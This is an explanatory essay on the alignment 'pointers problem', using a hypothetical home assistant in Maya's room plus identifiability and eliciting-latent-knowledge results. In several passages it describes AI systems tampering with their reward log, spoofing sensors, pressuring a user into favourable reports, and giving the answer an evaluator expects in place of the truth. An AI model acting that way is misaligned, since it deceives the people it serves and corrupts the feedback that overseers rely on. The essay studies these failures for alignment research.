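# Which Hidden Cause a Learned Value Concept Refers To: The Person, the Report or the Sensor

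## The question and a worked case: preference, report and record

AI systems often learn what counts as a good result from examples instead of written rules. People label some outcomes as good and others as bad, and training adjusts the system until its judgments match the labels. For a person's satisfaction to reach the training data, the person has to report it by saying or pressing something, and an instrument has to record the report. The system receives only the record. Its learned concept of "good" may then refer to the satisfaction, the report, or the record. As long as these three always occur together, the system's judgments will be the same whichever one the concept refers to.

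The ambiguity does little harm in a system that only sorts examples, but it matters in one that acts, because satisfying a person, getting the person to say they are satisfied and producing an entry in a file are different tasks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, often discuss this as the "pointers problem", the question of which thing in the world a learned goal points to.

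A *world model* is an AI system's internal model of what exists and what causes what, which it uses to predict its observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes in such a model the hidden state of the environment, how observations arise from that state, and how actions change it. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik described thinking as running an internal model of the world to anticipate events.

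A *latent variable*, or hidden cause, is a quantity in the model that the system does not observe and has to infer from its effects. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give Neptune as an example. Astronomers worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it in the sky. It stopped being latent for Johann Galle when he observed it through a telescope in September 1846. The same variable can therefore be latent for one observer and visible to another.

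A *causal graph* shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. A causal model built on such a graph describes which variables tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that it also predicts the effects of *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of just observing it. For example, wind turns an anemometer, so the reading is good evidence about the wind, but jamming the anemometer at zero does not stop the wind.

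The *value concept* is the part of a learned system that determines which outcomes count as good. Its *binding* is its relation to the variable it refers to in the world model. This is roughly like a column reference in a spreadsheet formula. The formula can calculate correctly and still read the wrong column, and if two columns have held the same numbers in every row so far, the results will not show which one it reads. Clicking on the cell reveals the reference, but a value concept learned from examples has no reference that anyone typed in.

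### Maya's room

Suppose a home assistant controls the heating, the lamps and the blinds in Maya's living room. Its designers want it to learn the value concept "Maya's preference is met", and they collect 1,000 training episodes. In each one the assistant sets up the room in some way, Maya walks in and says whether it is good, and a microphone with speech recognition writes a line to a log. Three yes-or-no variables describe what happened:

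- **P**, the preference: the room is as Maya wants it.
- **R**, the report: Maya says that it is good.
- **S**, the record: the speech log contains "good".

The causal graph is P → R → S. When the room is right, Maya says so, and her report puts "good" in the log. P is furthest *upstream*, at the start of the chain, and S, the training label, is furthest *downstream*. The assistant reads the log directly, but P and R are latent for it. It also has a thermometer and a light sensor, which help its world model infer P and R.

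No arrow runs directly from P to the label, so P can affect training only through what Maya says and what the microphone records. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the same gap with an AI weather reporter. The weather reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed but no measurement of sunshine, so the developers cannot score an answer about sunshine against the actual sunshine.

In the clean version of the case, all three variables agree in every episode. Maya never says "good" out of politeness, and the microphone never records her answer incorrectly. If 600 episodes were good and 400 bad, a value concept bound to P, R or S gives the right verdict in all 1,000. Real logs contain mistakes, which change the argument, but the clean version leaves them out to show that the difficulty exists without them.

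The bindings lead to different verdicts only in situations that the training episodes did not include. Each of the table's last three columns gives the value of one variable, which is also the verdict of a value concept bound to that variable.

| Situation | P | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the 600 good episodes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: the 400 bad episodes | no | no | no |
| The room is right, but Maya has lost her voice | yes | no | no |
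| The room is right and Maya says so, but the microphone is unplugged | yes | yes | no |
| The room is cold, and Maya says "good" to end the conversation | no | yes | yes |
| The room is cold, Maya is out, and the assistant has typed "good" into the log | no | no | yes |

Now let the assistant become capable, and give it a speaker, a voice and access to the household's files.

If the assistant's concept refers to P, it adjusts the room to what Maya wants. On an evening when she wants 19 degrees and one dim lamp, it provides them, whether or not she is able to comment. Her words and the log still matter because they are its best evidence about P, so it has a reason to keep the microphone in repair and to prefer a frank answer to a polite one.

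If the concept refers to R, the assistant's goal is to get a favourable report from Maya. Adjusting the room is one way to get it, and often a decent one. But the assistant might also ask while she is hurrying out of the door or repeat the question until she gives in, and the concept doesn't rule out lies or threats either.

If the concept refers to S, the assistant can satisfy it even when Maya is not at home. It can play a recording of her voice to the microphone or append a line to the file. Appending the line takes a few milliseconds, whereas heating a cold room takes half an hour.

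The assistant that writes in the log may have an accurate world model, which represents that the room is cold and that Maya will be annoyed. But its value concept takes its input from a different variable. Better knowledge of the world would therefore not fix the problem, and would probably give the assistant more ways to produce the entry.

A weak assistant would behave the same way under all three bindings. It controls only the heating, the lamps and the blinds, so it can affect S only through R, and R only through P, and each binding leads to the same well-kept room. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from a wiki that hosted much early writing on alignment, presents a toy version of this problem. In the first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range. Within that range, a group of environmental variables stays at zero, and while they are at zero, the reward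 signal equals the variable the designers care about. When the range widens, some of the variables that were at zero can take other values, and some of those values yield reward with less effort and without the intended result. The reward matched the intended variable in the training data because the agent could not yet take the actions that would make them differ.

The same page gives a more everyday example, in which the goal is an apricot on a plate and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing one. Arbital lists four ways this can fail: the AI can make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change what a press transmits, or take over the reward channel itself. In Maya's house, the fake apricot corresponds to a mismatch between preference and report. The other three failures occur later in the chain, where the record no longer reflects what Maya meant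 to report.

### A fourth candidate

The value concept could also refer to whatever was labelled good in this training set, which, like P, R and S, fits the 1,000 episodes. Demski (2018) raised this possibility in *Stable Pointers to Value II* while examining a seemingly natural repair for a system that fools its own camera. The repair is to let the AI first build a world model purely for prediction, and then to train a value concept that reads the state of that model instead of the raw camera image. In Demski's bridge-building example, if all goes well, the system rejects a new trick, such as playing a film of a bridge to its own camera, because the plan builds no bridge.

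But the labelling is also an event in the world, and a good enough world model will include it. "Building a bridge" could then mean exactly those physical situations that someone recorded and labelled as bridges for this system's training set. This differs from "whatever people would call a bridge", which also covers new cases. It also differs from S in Maya's case, because the speech log keeps growing after training ends and the training set does not.

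The fourth candidate fits the training labels at least as well as the intended concept by construction, and more examples cannot rule it out. Suppose Maya's designers stage an episode in which someone plays a recording of her voice in a cold room, and they correct the label by hand to "bad". The uncorrected log entry disagrees with the label, so S no longer fits. The fourth candidate still fits, because the staged episode is labelled bad in the training set. To refute it, the designers would need an example labelled both good and bad.

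How an assistant would act on such a concept depends on whether the set is read as closed. If it is closed, no future room can belong to it, and the concept offers no guidance. If the designers go on training, or the assistant can reach the files, more good outcomes means more episodes in the set with the right label, and the assistant is back to tampering, this time with the training data. Perhaps no realistic learner would settle on this concept, but that would depend on which hypotheses the learner favours, which the 1,000 episodes do not show.

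### The question

What, if anything, makes the value concept refer to P?

The concept's name does not settle what it refers to. The designers call it "Maya's preference is met", but the training procedure in this case compares verdicts with labels, and it would run identically if they had called it "log entry present". Their intention affects the assistant only through their choices about which episodes to include, what kind of learner to use, and what else to let the assistant observe or try. Any of those choices might settle what the concept refers to. It is also possible that nothing does, and that the concept has no definite referent while the candidates still agree.

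Two assumptions keep the question narrow. The first is that Maya's wants are fixed, since an assistant could otherwise make P true by getting Maya to like a cold room. The second is that the assistant's world model contains a variable that matches P. Friedl and colleagues similarly assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, and they identify a mismatch between their variables as an unsolved problem. That problem may be large if, as Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem*, human values are functions of latent variables in people's own world models. Under both assumptions, the model contains all the candidates, and the remaining question is why the concept should refer to one of them rather than the others.

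### Where the question comes from

In AI, the question goes back to a group of wiki pages that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2016 on learning goals about the causes of sense data. One of them, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, traces a label back from a button press, through a human judgement, to a strawberry. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), put the question on a research agenda under the heading "generalizable environmental goals". Its example is a system that should put food in a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. Such data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal, because an object that merely looks and weighs the same as food could produce the same data. Demski took up the question in 2018, and in 2020 Wentworth borrowed the word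 "pointers" from Demski's posts for the more general problem.

The shortest statement is that of Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. A teacher shows an AI some objects through a webcam and classifies them. The teacher means that a certain cause of this image is a strawberry. The AI may learn instead that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry, and it can satisfy that concept by holding a picture in front of the webcam. The open problem is how to get the first kind of concept and not the second. Yudkowsky adds a "toy" version, which the page itself calls still pretty difficult: exhibit an algorithm that meets five conditions. With Maya's case filled in, they are:

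- (a) It has a causal model of its environment. For the assistant, this is the chain P → R → S.
- (b) It can learn concepts over any level of that model, sense data included. P, R and S must all be available as referents.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- (d) It has the potential ability to spoof its own senses or to make fake versions of objects. The assistant can write to the log.
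- (e) It demonstrably learns the goal about the cause, in that it pursues only this goal even when it has the option to spoof itself. The assistant heats the room while the log lies open.

Conditions (b) and (d) rule out false successes. An algorithm that could represent only physical objects would pass only because the designers had made the choice for it. If the assistant could not touch the log, its good behaviour would be compatible with all three bindings. Arbital designs its own toy problem to rule out a related false success. If a sensor reading always matches the intended variable and the agent can never disturb the match, an agent that seems to pursue the variable may have learned to pursue the reading instead.

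Maya's case is harder than the toy challenge in one respect. Yudkowsky contrasts goals about sense data with goals about their causes. Here only the record, S, is sense data. Maya's report, R, and her preference, P, are both causes of it, and R is the nearer one. An assistant that left the log alone but badgered Maya until she said "good" would be pursuing a goal about a cause of its sense data, as the challenge asks, but the cause would be R when it should be P. A test for this case therefore has to give the assistant a way to get Maya to say "good" without fixing the room, as well as a way to fake the entry.

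## When data cannot identify a hidden cause

In Maya's case the preference, the report and the record all fit the same 1,000 episodes. Statisticians have terms for this kind of tie. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the model's parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model *identifiable* if no two settings give the same distribution over observations. In symbols, if Pr(x | θ₁) = Pr(x | θ₂) for every observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂. Settings that give the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*, and all the settings equivalent to one another form an *equivalence class*.

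The definition compares whole distributions, which a learner would know only after infinitely many observations. So if a model fails the test, neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm will help.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If someone tosses a biased coin often enough, the share of heads reveals its bias, so the bias is identifiable. A program could replace the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The share of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives about 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. The printouts therefore identify the ratio, but not μ or σ. Statisticians call such a model identifiable *up to* some ambiguity, which here is a common scaling of μ and σ.

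The conditions under which the observations were made also matter. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose output varies with a condition, such as the environment, and counts two models as equivalent if they agree under every condition observed so far. Two equivalent models can still disagree under an unobserved condition. Maya's assistant has observed only conditions in which nobody has tampered with the log.

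Data can fail to answer two easily confused questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The *structure question* is which hidden variables exist and which arrows connect them. The *binding question* is which of those variables the value concept refers to.

### The structure question: arrows

Suppose, generously, that a learner can observe P, R and S directly and only has to work out which causes which. Some noise makes the example more informative. The room is right in 60% of episodes. Maya says "good" in 90% of the right rooms and 20% of the wrong ones, and the log shows "good" 95% of the time when she says it and 10% when she doesn't.

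Under the true graph, P → R → S, the probability that all three variables are "yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.513. The reversed graph, S → R → P, gives the same probability. The log records "good" in 62.7% of episodes, Maya says "good" in 93.9% of those, and the room is right in 87.1% of the episodes in which she says it. In P ← R → S, the report comes first. Maya says "good" in 62% of episodes, and her report separately produces a right room (87.1%) and a "good" in the log (95%), which again gives 0.513. The three graphs also match on the other seven combinations of "yes" and "no", because the same joint distribution can be factored in any of these orders.

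All three graphs imply the same independence, which is that the log carries no further information about the room once we know what Maya said. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that graphs that encode exactly the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. Observational data alone cannot distinguish between these graphs, although they imply different results if someone intervenes.

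| Graph | Someone forces Maya's report | Someone edits the log |
|---|---|---|
| P → R → S | The log changes; the room is no better or worse | Nothing else changes |
| S → R → P | The room changes; the log does not | The report and the room both change |
| P ← R → S | The room and the log both change | Nothing else changes |

Observation does rule out some graphs. In P → R ← S, the preference and the record are independent causes of the report. They would therefore be uncorrelated overall, but in these numbers they are strongly correlated.

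People know that editing a log does not warm a room because they know the order of events and how microphones work, but neither fact is in the table of joint frequencies. Assumptions about the shape of the noise can sometimes replace this knowledge. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, if two variables are Gaussian (they follow bell curves) and one is a linear function of the other plus noise, a regression fits equally well in both directions. If they are not Gaussian, the direction becomes identifiable. Interventions can also distinguish the graphs. Maya's case is harder to resolve without noise, because three variables that always agree fit even the order R → P → S.

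### The structure question: variables

A learner also has to work out what the hidden variables are. Let warmth, W, and brightness, B, vary independently across rooms, each following a *standard Gaussian*, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant sees only sensor readings, each of which mixes the two. For example, the thermometer hangs near a lamp, so it shows W + 0.2B.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define two new variables:

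U = (W + B)/√2 and V = (B − W)/√2

U and V each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so U and V are again independent standard Gaussians. A scatter plot of W against B is a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same after any rotation about that centre.

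The sensor readings cannot show whether the hidden causes are W and B or U and V. The thermometer's W + 0.2B equals 0.85U − 0.57V, so a learner that models the causes as U and V can predict the same readings with the same probabilities by using different coefficients. As Moran and Aragam point out, any other rotation angle also works, so infinitely many pairs of causes fit the data equally well.

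The choice would matter to Maya. If she wants warmth and the assistant's value concept refers to U, the assistant can score well in a cold room by turning up the lamps. The assumption that the assistant's world model contains a variable matching P sets this problem aside, but the rotation example suggests that this is a strong assumption.

The ambiguity in this example arises because warmth and brightness are Gaussian. If they were instead spread evenly over a fixed range, the scatter plot would be a square, and turning it by 45 degrees would give a diamond, where an extreme value of U forces V close to 0. U and V would then no longer be independent, so the learner could reject them as the hidden causes. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, uses this dependence. Its central theorem, due to Comon, applies to linear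 mixtures. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) gives the theorem's condition that at most one source may be Gaussian.

Even then, ICA recovers the sources only *up to permutation and rescaling*. Permutation means that the order of the recovered sources is arbitrary. Rescaling means that doubling a source and halving its coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged. Both ambiguities are harmless in most scientific work, but they can matter when a goal depends on the result. The scale factor can be negative, in which case a learner with the goal of increasing the recovered "warmth" would cool the room. And because the order is arbitrary, it doesn't show what each source represents.

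Moran and Aragam similarly point out that identifying a factor does not show that it corresponds to a meaningful concept, and that researchers often use labels to make that connection. In Maya's house, the labels come from the speech log, which is the channel in doubt. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call *block-level* identifiability a weaker but often more realistic standard. It requires recovering groups of variables, but not separating the variables within each group. A method that meets this standard could recover a block for "Maya's reaction to the room" in which her preference and her report are still mixed together.

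### When the mixing is nonlinear

Real sensors rarely mix their inputs linearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function and the observations are independent draws, the sources are not identifiable, even when none is Gaussian. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) attributes to them two general ways of building false solutions.

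One is the *Darmois construction*, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) sets out formally. It replaces each thermometer reading with its percentile among all thermometer readings, and each light reading with its percentile among only those episodes that had the same thermometer reading. The second percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first one is, so the two are independent, however strongly the original readings depend on each other. Together they also determine the original readings. A learner looking for two independent hidden causes could therefore settle on this pair, although the first "cause" is just the thermometer reading on a new scale and still includes heat from the lamp. Starting with the light sensor would give a different pair.

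The other construction transforms the true sources without changing their joint distribution. With the round Gaussian cloud, one can rotate every point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Each ring of points rotates onto itself, so the cloud keeps its shape, but each new coordinate is now a mixture of W and B.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this line of argument to modern neural networks. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one real factor, such as an object's size, changes only one component of the representation. They proved that any two or more independent factors with a joint density can be transformed, in infinitely many invertible ways, into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones.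 A method that sees only the observations cannot distinguish the original factors from the new ones, so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors.

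These theorems concern arbitrary data and learners with no useful preferences among hypotheses. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, so some models may learn the true factors anyway. Hyvärinen and colleagues review ways to restore identifiability in the nonlinear case, for instance by using the order of a time series or an extra observed variable that shifts the sources' distributions. So the structure question is often answerable, provided that the learner can use something besides independent observations.

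### The binding question

Suppose the assistant already has the answer to the structure question. Its world model contains P, R and S, the arrows point the right way, and every probability is exact. What can it learn about the binding from the 1,000 clean episodes?

All three variables equal the label in every clean episode, so each binding gives every observed label, and therefore the whole training set, probability 1. By Bayes' rule, a learner's odds after seeing the data are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1. A learner that started with odds of 5:3:2 on P, R and S still has those odds after 1,000 episodes, or after a million. In identifiability terms, P, R and S form an equivalence class.

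An accurate world model does not favour S. Such a model represents the fact that the labels come straight from the log, so the best way to predict a label is to look at the log, but the prediction is the same whichever variable the assistant values. A person can know exactly how a thermometer works without caring about the height of the mercury. If the assistant keeps prediction and valuation separate in this way, the labels test only its predictions, not its binding. If the value concept itself has to produce the labels, all three bindings can produce them. Friedl and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for training an AI to report honestly.

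A device's binding can also be settled when the structure question has no answer. For example, an engineer has wired an ordinary thermostat's target to one sensor, but the thermostat has no model of the house.

### What capable agents must learn

There is a good theoretical case that a sufficiently capable agent must get the structure question roughly right. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, its *utility*. Someone then changes the environment by forcing a variable to some value, shifting it or flipping it, or by choosing among such changes at random, and the agent knows which change was made. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility. If the agent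 has a small *regret*, meaning that it loses a little expected utility compared with the best possible policy, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors then grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak arrows in the graph.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the assistant bets on whether the log will show "good" and wins a point if it is right. With probability q, someone gets Maya to say "good"; otherwise they blank the log. With the earlier numbers, "good" appears with probability 0.95q, so an optimal bettor switches from "no" to "yes" when q passes 0.526. An observer who sees this switch can divide 0.5 by 0.526 to get 0.95, the chance that the microphone picks up a "good", without looking inside the assistant. Other mixtures of interventions give the other probabilities.

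The theorem's conditions are demanding:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility.
- The observer must know the utility function.

The third condition excludes an assistant that heats the room, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that influence the environment. Even under all four conditions, the result has exceptions in environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

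Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent observes it fully, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy is deterministic. It can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. For a transition with true probability p, an observer can then extract an estimate from the policy whose error is at most

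√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. To get the estimate, the observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "at most k of these attempts succeed" and "more than k succeed", and notes the k at which the agent switches. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because they can be optimal without any such model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

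These results make it more plausible that a capable assistant's world model will distinguish Maya's preference from the log. It must do so before its value concept can refer to one rather than the other. The results do not prove that P is a separate internal variable, since they show only that the policy encodes the information.

These theorems cannot answer the binding question, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues describe how any two of a world model, a goal and a policy can be used to work out the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem shows how to infer a world model from a policy and a goal. Richens and Everitt likewise assume a known utility function, and they also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies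 for any utility defined over its variables. Three assistants that value P, R and S could therefore have exactly the same world model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees a model of the causes of an agent's utility. For an agent that values the record, those causes include the report and the preference. An assistant that cares only about its log would therefore still need an accurate model of what Maya wants, so finding such a model inside it would not show that it cares about what she wants.

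Hidden variables weaken the guarantee further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of the environment, but only for goals phrased in terms of the environment's true states. If the goals are phrased in terms of observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In Maya's house, "the room is right" is a goal about the true state, while "the log shows 'good'" is a goal about an observation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance. It shows that under partial observability, an agent that performs this well must track the distinctions its tasks test, but this does not determine the hidden dynamics. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states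 its goals never test. The clean episodes never test the difference between P, R and S, so training on them alone need not even produce a world model that separates the three.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a goal from behaviour, and an observer could use it to find out which variable a trained assistant values. But Richens and colleagues note that behaviour fully determines the goal only if the observer knows the best policy in several environments. Maya's living room counts as only one environment as long as the three variables agree.

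## What human feedback leaves open, with and without labelling errors

Developers usually hope to give an AI its goal through feedback. Someone looks at what the AI did or said and marks it good or bad, as Maya does each time she walks into the room. If the feedback contains no mistakes, the preference, the report and the record all fit it equally well. When there are mistakes, the record seems to fit best, even though it is the wrong goal. The strength of this argument from mistakes depends on which part of the AI has to match the labels.

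### Feedback without mistakes

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for its owners to understand. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the owners pick plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the owners add a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer.

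Two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. They disagree only when the video would mislead a person, which is when the owners most need the truth. The direct translator corresponds roughly to P in Maya's house, and the human simulator to R.

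Friedl and colleagues make this problem precise with *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node stands for the score it gets in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. A variable with no arrow to a decision is latent for that decision.

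The person or mechanism giving feedback also has a node, called the evaluator E, with its own incoming arrows. Even an evaluator that receives the same data as the AI may infer much less from it. In one of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser scans, but the operator cannot interpret them.

Suppose Maya's assistant also has to say every evening whether the room is as Maya wants it. The correct answer is P, but the designers never observe P, so the assistant gets one point if its answer matches the log.

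Rewarding true answers still looks like a sensible way to get honest ones. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the AI's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. But if an AI is capable enough, and what it observes is enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. An evaluator who could always check the truth would then reward honesty by rewarding true answers. The difficulty comes from questions whose answers the evaluator cannot check.

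In one example, a human engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set is right. An AI can fit these labels by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say about it. With 1,000 training snippets, either policy matches all 1,000 labels. If the AI is then given 100 snippets with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, it will label all 100 "incorrect" if it predicts correctness, but "correct" if it predicts what the engineer would say.

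The general result needs three definitions:

- An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of conditions if it finds the best possible policy in each of them. A condition here is a version of the environment, for instance one in which a sensor has jammed.
- A training environment is *ambiguous* between two utility functions if, in every training condition, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
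- One utility function *diverges substantially* from another if there is some condition in which every policy that is optimal for the one does very badly by the other.

Suppose a training procedure may output any agent that is robustly capable in the training conditions. Suppose also that the training environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function U and another function Ũ that diverges substantially from it. Lemma 1 of the paper states that the procedure may then output an agent that pursues Ũ outside the training conditions and performs very badly as measured by U.

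To prove this, consider an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere. Its policies are optimal for Ũ in the training conditions, so by ambiguity they are also optimal for U there, and the procedure may output this agent. By divergence, it fails badly at U in some condition outside training. Maya's assistant fits this description if it values entries in the log but has so far controlled only the heating, the lamps and the blinds.

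Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to feedback. Let U reward the answer most likely to be true, and let Ũ reward agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, the same policies are optimal for both. If it makes mistakes in some other condition, U and Ũ can reward different answers there. So training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, a system that gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct instead of the answer it believes. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a committee or software.

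### How much the impossibility theorem rules out

The theorem establishes only that training "may" produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely that is. It covers training procedures that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem would therefore hold whether evaluation simulators turned up in every training run or in one run in a million.

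The conclusion is not surprising if training is indifferent, because a procedure that could output any agent in a set could output a bad one. It is harder to tell whether real training is indifferent. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, starts from particular weights and reaches some solutions more easily than others. A bias towards honest agents would end the indifference if the developers had grounds for believing in it. If nobody knew about the bias, the AI would still be honest, but nobody would be justified in relying on it.

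The paper's abstract describes the result as a limit on feedback-based training that "depends only on agent behaviour". That description fits a developer who inspects only an agent's scores, but it fits gradient descent less well, because the outcome of gradient descent also depends on the architecture and the starting point. The theorem is probably best read as a limit on what a developer can conclude from scores, since even a perfect score on perfect feedback is not enough to show that an AI is honest.

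The formal model also sets aside several practical problems:

- The AI and the developers share one set of variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The AI is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Questions ask only for the value of a variable, and the AI replies with its single best guess, without probabilities.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it sees too little.
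- The AI makes the best possible use of its own model.

Most of these assumptions make honesty easier to get, so dropping them would not help the developers. If the AI had no variable for Maya's preference, for example, it would be hard to define an honest answer about it. Dropping the assumption that the AI is optimal might help, because a limited AI might be bad at simulating people, or might need more computation to simulate them than to translate what it already represents. The theorem does not cover such a case.

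Friedl and colleagues explain why economists' methods for rewarding honesty do not solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, and the auction works with whatever goals the bidders already have. Training has to shape the AI's goals so that it keeps answering honestly in use, when nobody scores its answers.

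### Feedback with mistakes

Perfect labels are rare, and Yudkowsky's strawberry argument concerns labels with errors. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam. A second person watches and presses a button whenever a strawberry is there, but once slips and presses it by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. "Something pressed the button" matches the label for that example, while "a strawberry is on the pedestal" does not.

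The argument has five premises:

1. The labels come at the end of a causal chain that runs from the strawberry, through what the person sees and judges, to the button.
2. Things other than strawberries affect the later links. A banana peel can, and so can a convincing plastic strawberry.
3. A concept about a later link automatically takes in the earlier causes, because they act through that link. A concept about an earlier link leaves out whatever enters afterwards.
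4. A sufficiently intelligent AI can represent the later links, including human psychology and the force on the button.
5. Training favours the concept that best separates the positive labels from the negative ones.

It follows that training a sufficiently intelligent AI favours "whatever makes someone or something press the button". *AGI Ruin*, a later list of reasons for pessimism from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, strengthens the second premise. It argues that people who rate an AI's outputs make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings has to model those errors.

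The third premise is close to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In a chain P → R → S, P can carry no more information about S than R does. In the noisy version of Maya's case, where she and the microphone both sometimes err, someone who already knows P for each of 1,000 episodes needs about 679 more bits to write down the log, compared with about 356 for someone who knows R and none for someone who knows S.

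The fourth premise makes the problem hard to notice early. An AI with no model of people or buttons does best with the concept "strawberry". The downstream concept becomes available only once the AI understands the person at the button, which may be long after its developers have stopped worrying about whether it learned "strawberry".

Friedl and colleagues prove something similar in Theorem 5.1. They call an evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if, in some training situation, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the AI observes. When training contains a learnable mistake, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The agent scores a point by matching the evaluator's verdict, so its best answer is the verdict it expects, even when it believes something else. The theorem also requires the demanding conditions of Richens and Everitt's result.

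Learnable mistakes are rarer than partly predictable ones. Suppose that Maya is politer in front of guests and calls a cold room "good" on 70% of such evenings. If the assistant can see the guests and the thermometer, the honest answer, "no", matches her report on only 30% of these evenings, so the assistant scores best by answering "yes". If she is polite on only 40% of them, the honest answer matches on 60% and is still best, although guests make her report much less reliable. A banana peel would therefore stop honest answers from scoring best only if the AI could see the peel and an accidental press were more likely than not when it was there.

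Yudkowsky's argument requires less than this. A learner that must give probabilities for the labels does better by learning any regularity in the mistakes, and would do best to put the chance of a "good" label on the politer evenings at 40%. This doesn't apply to mistakes that nothing in the AI's input helps to predict. Friedl and colleagues call these mistakes noisy, and note that an AI may still have an incentive to be honest when its evaluator makes only noisy mistakes.

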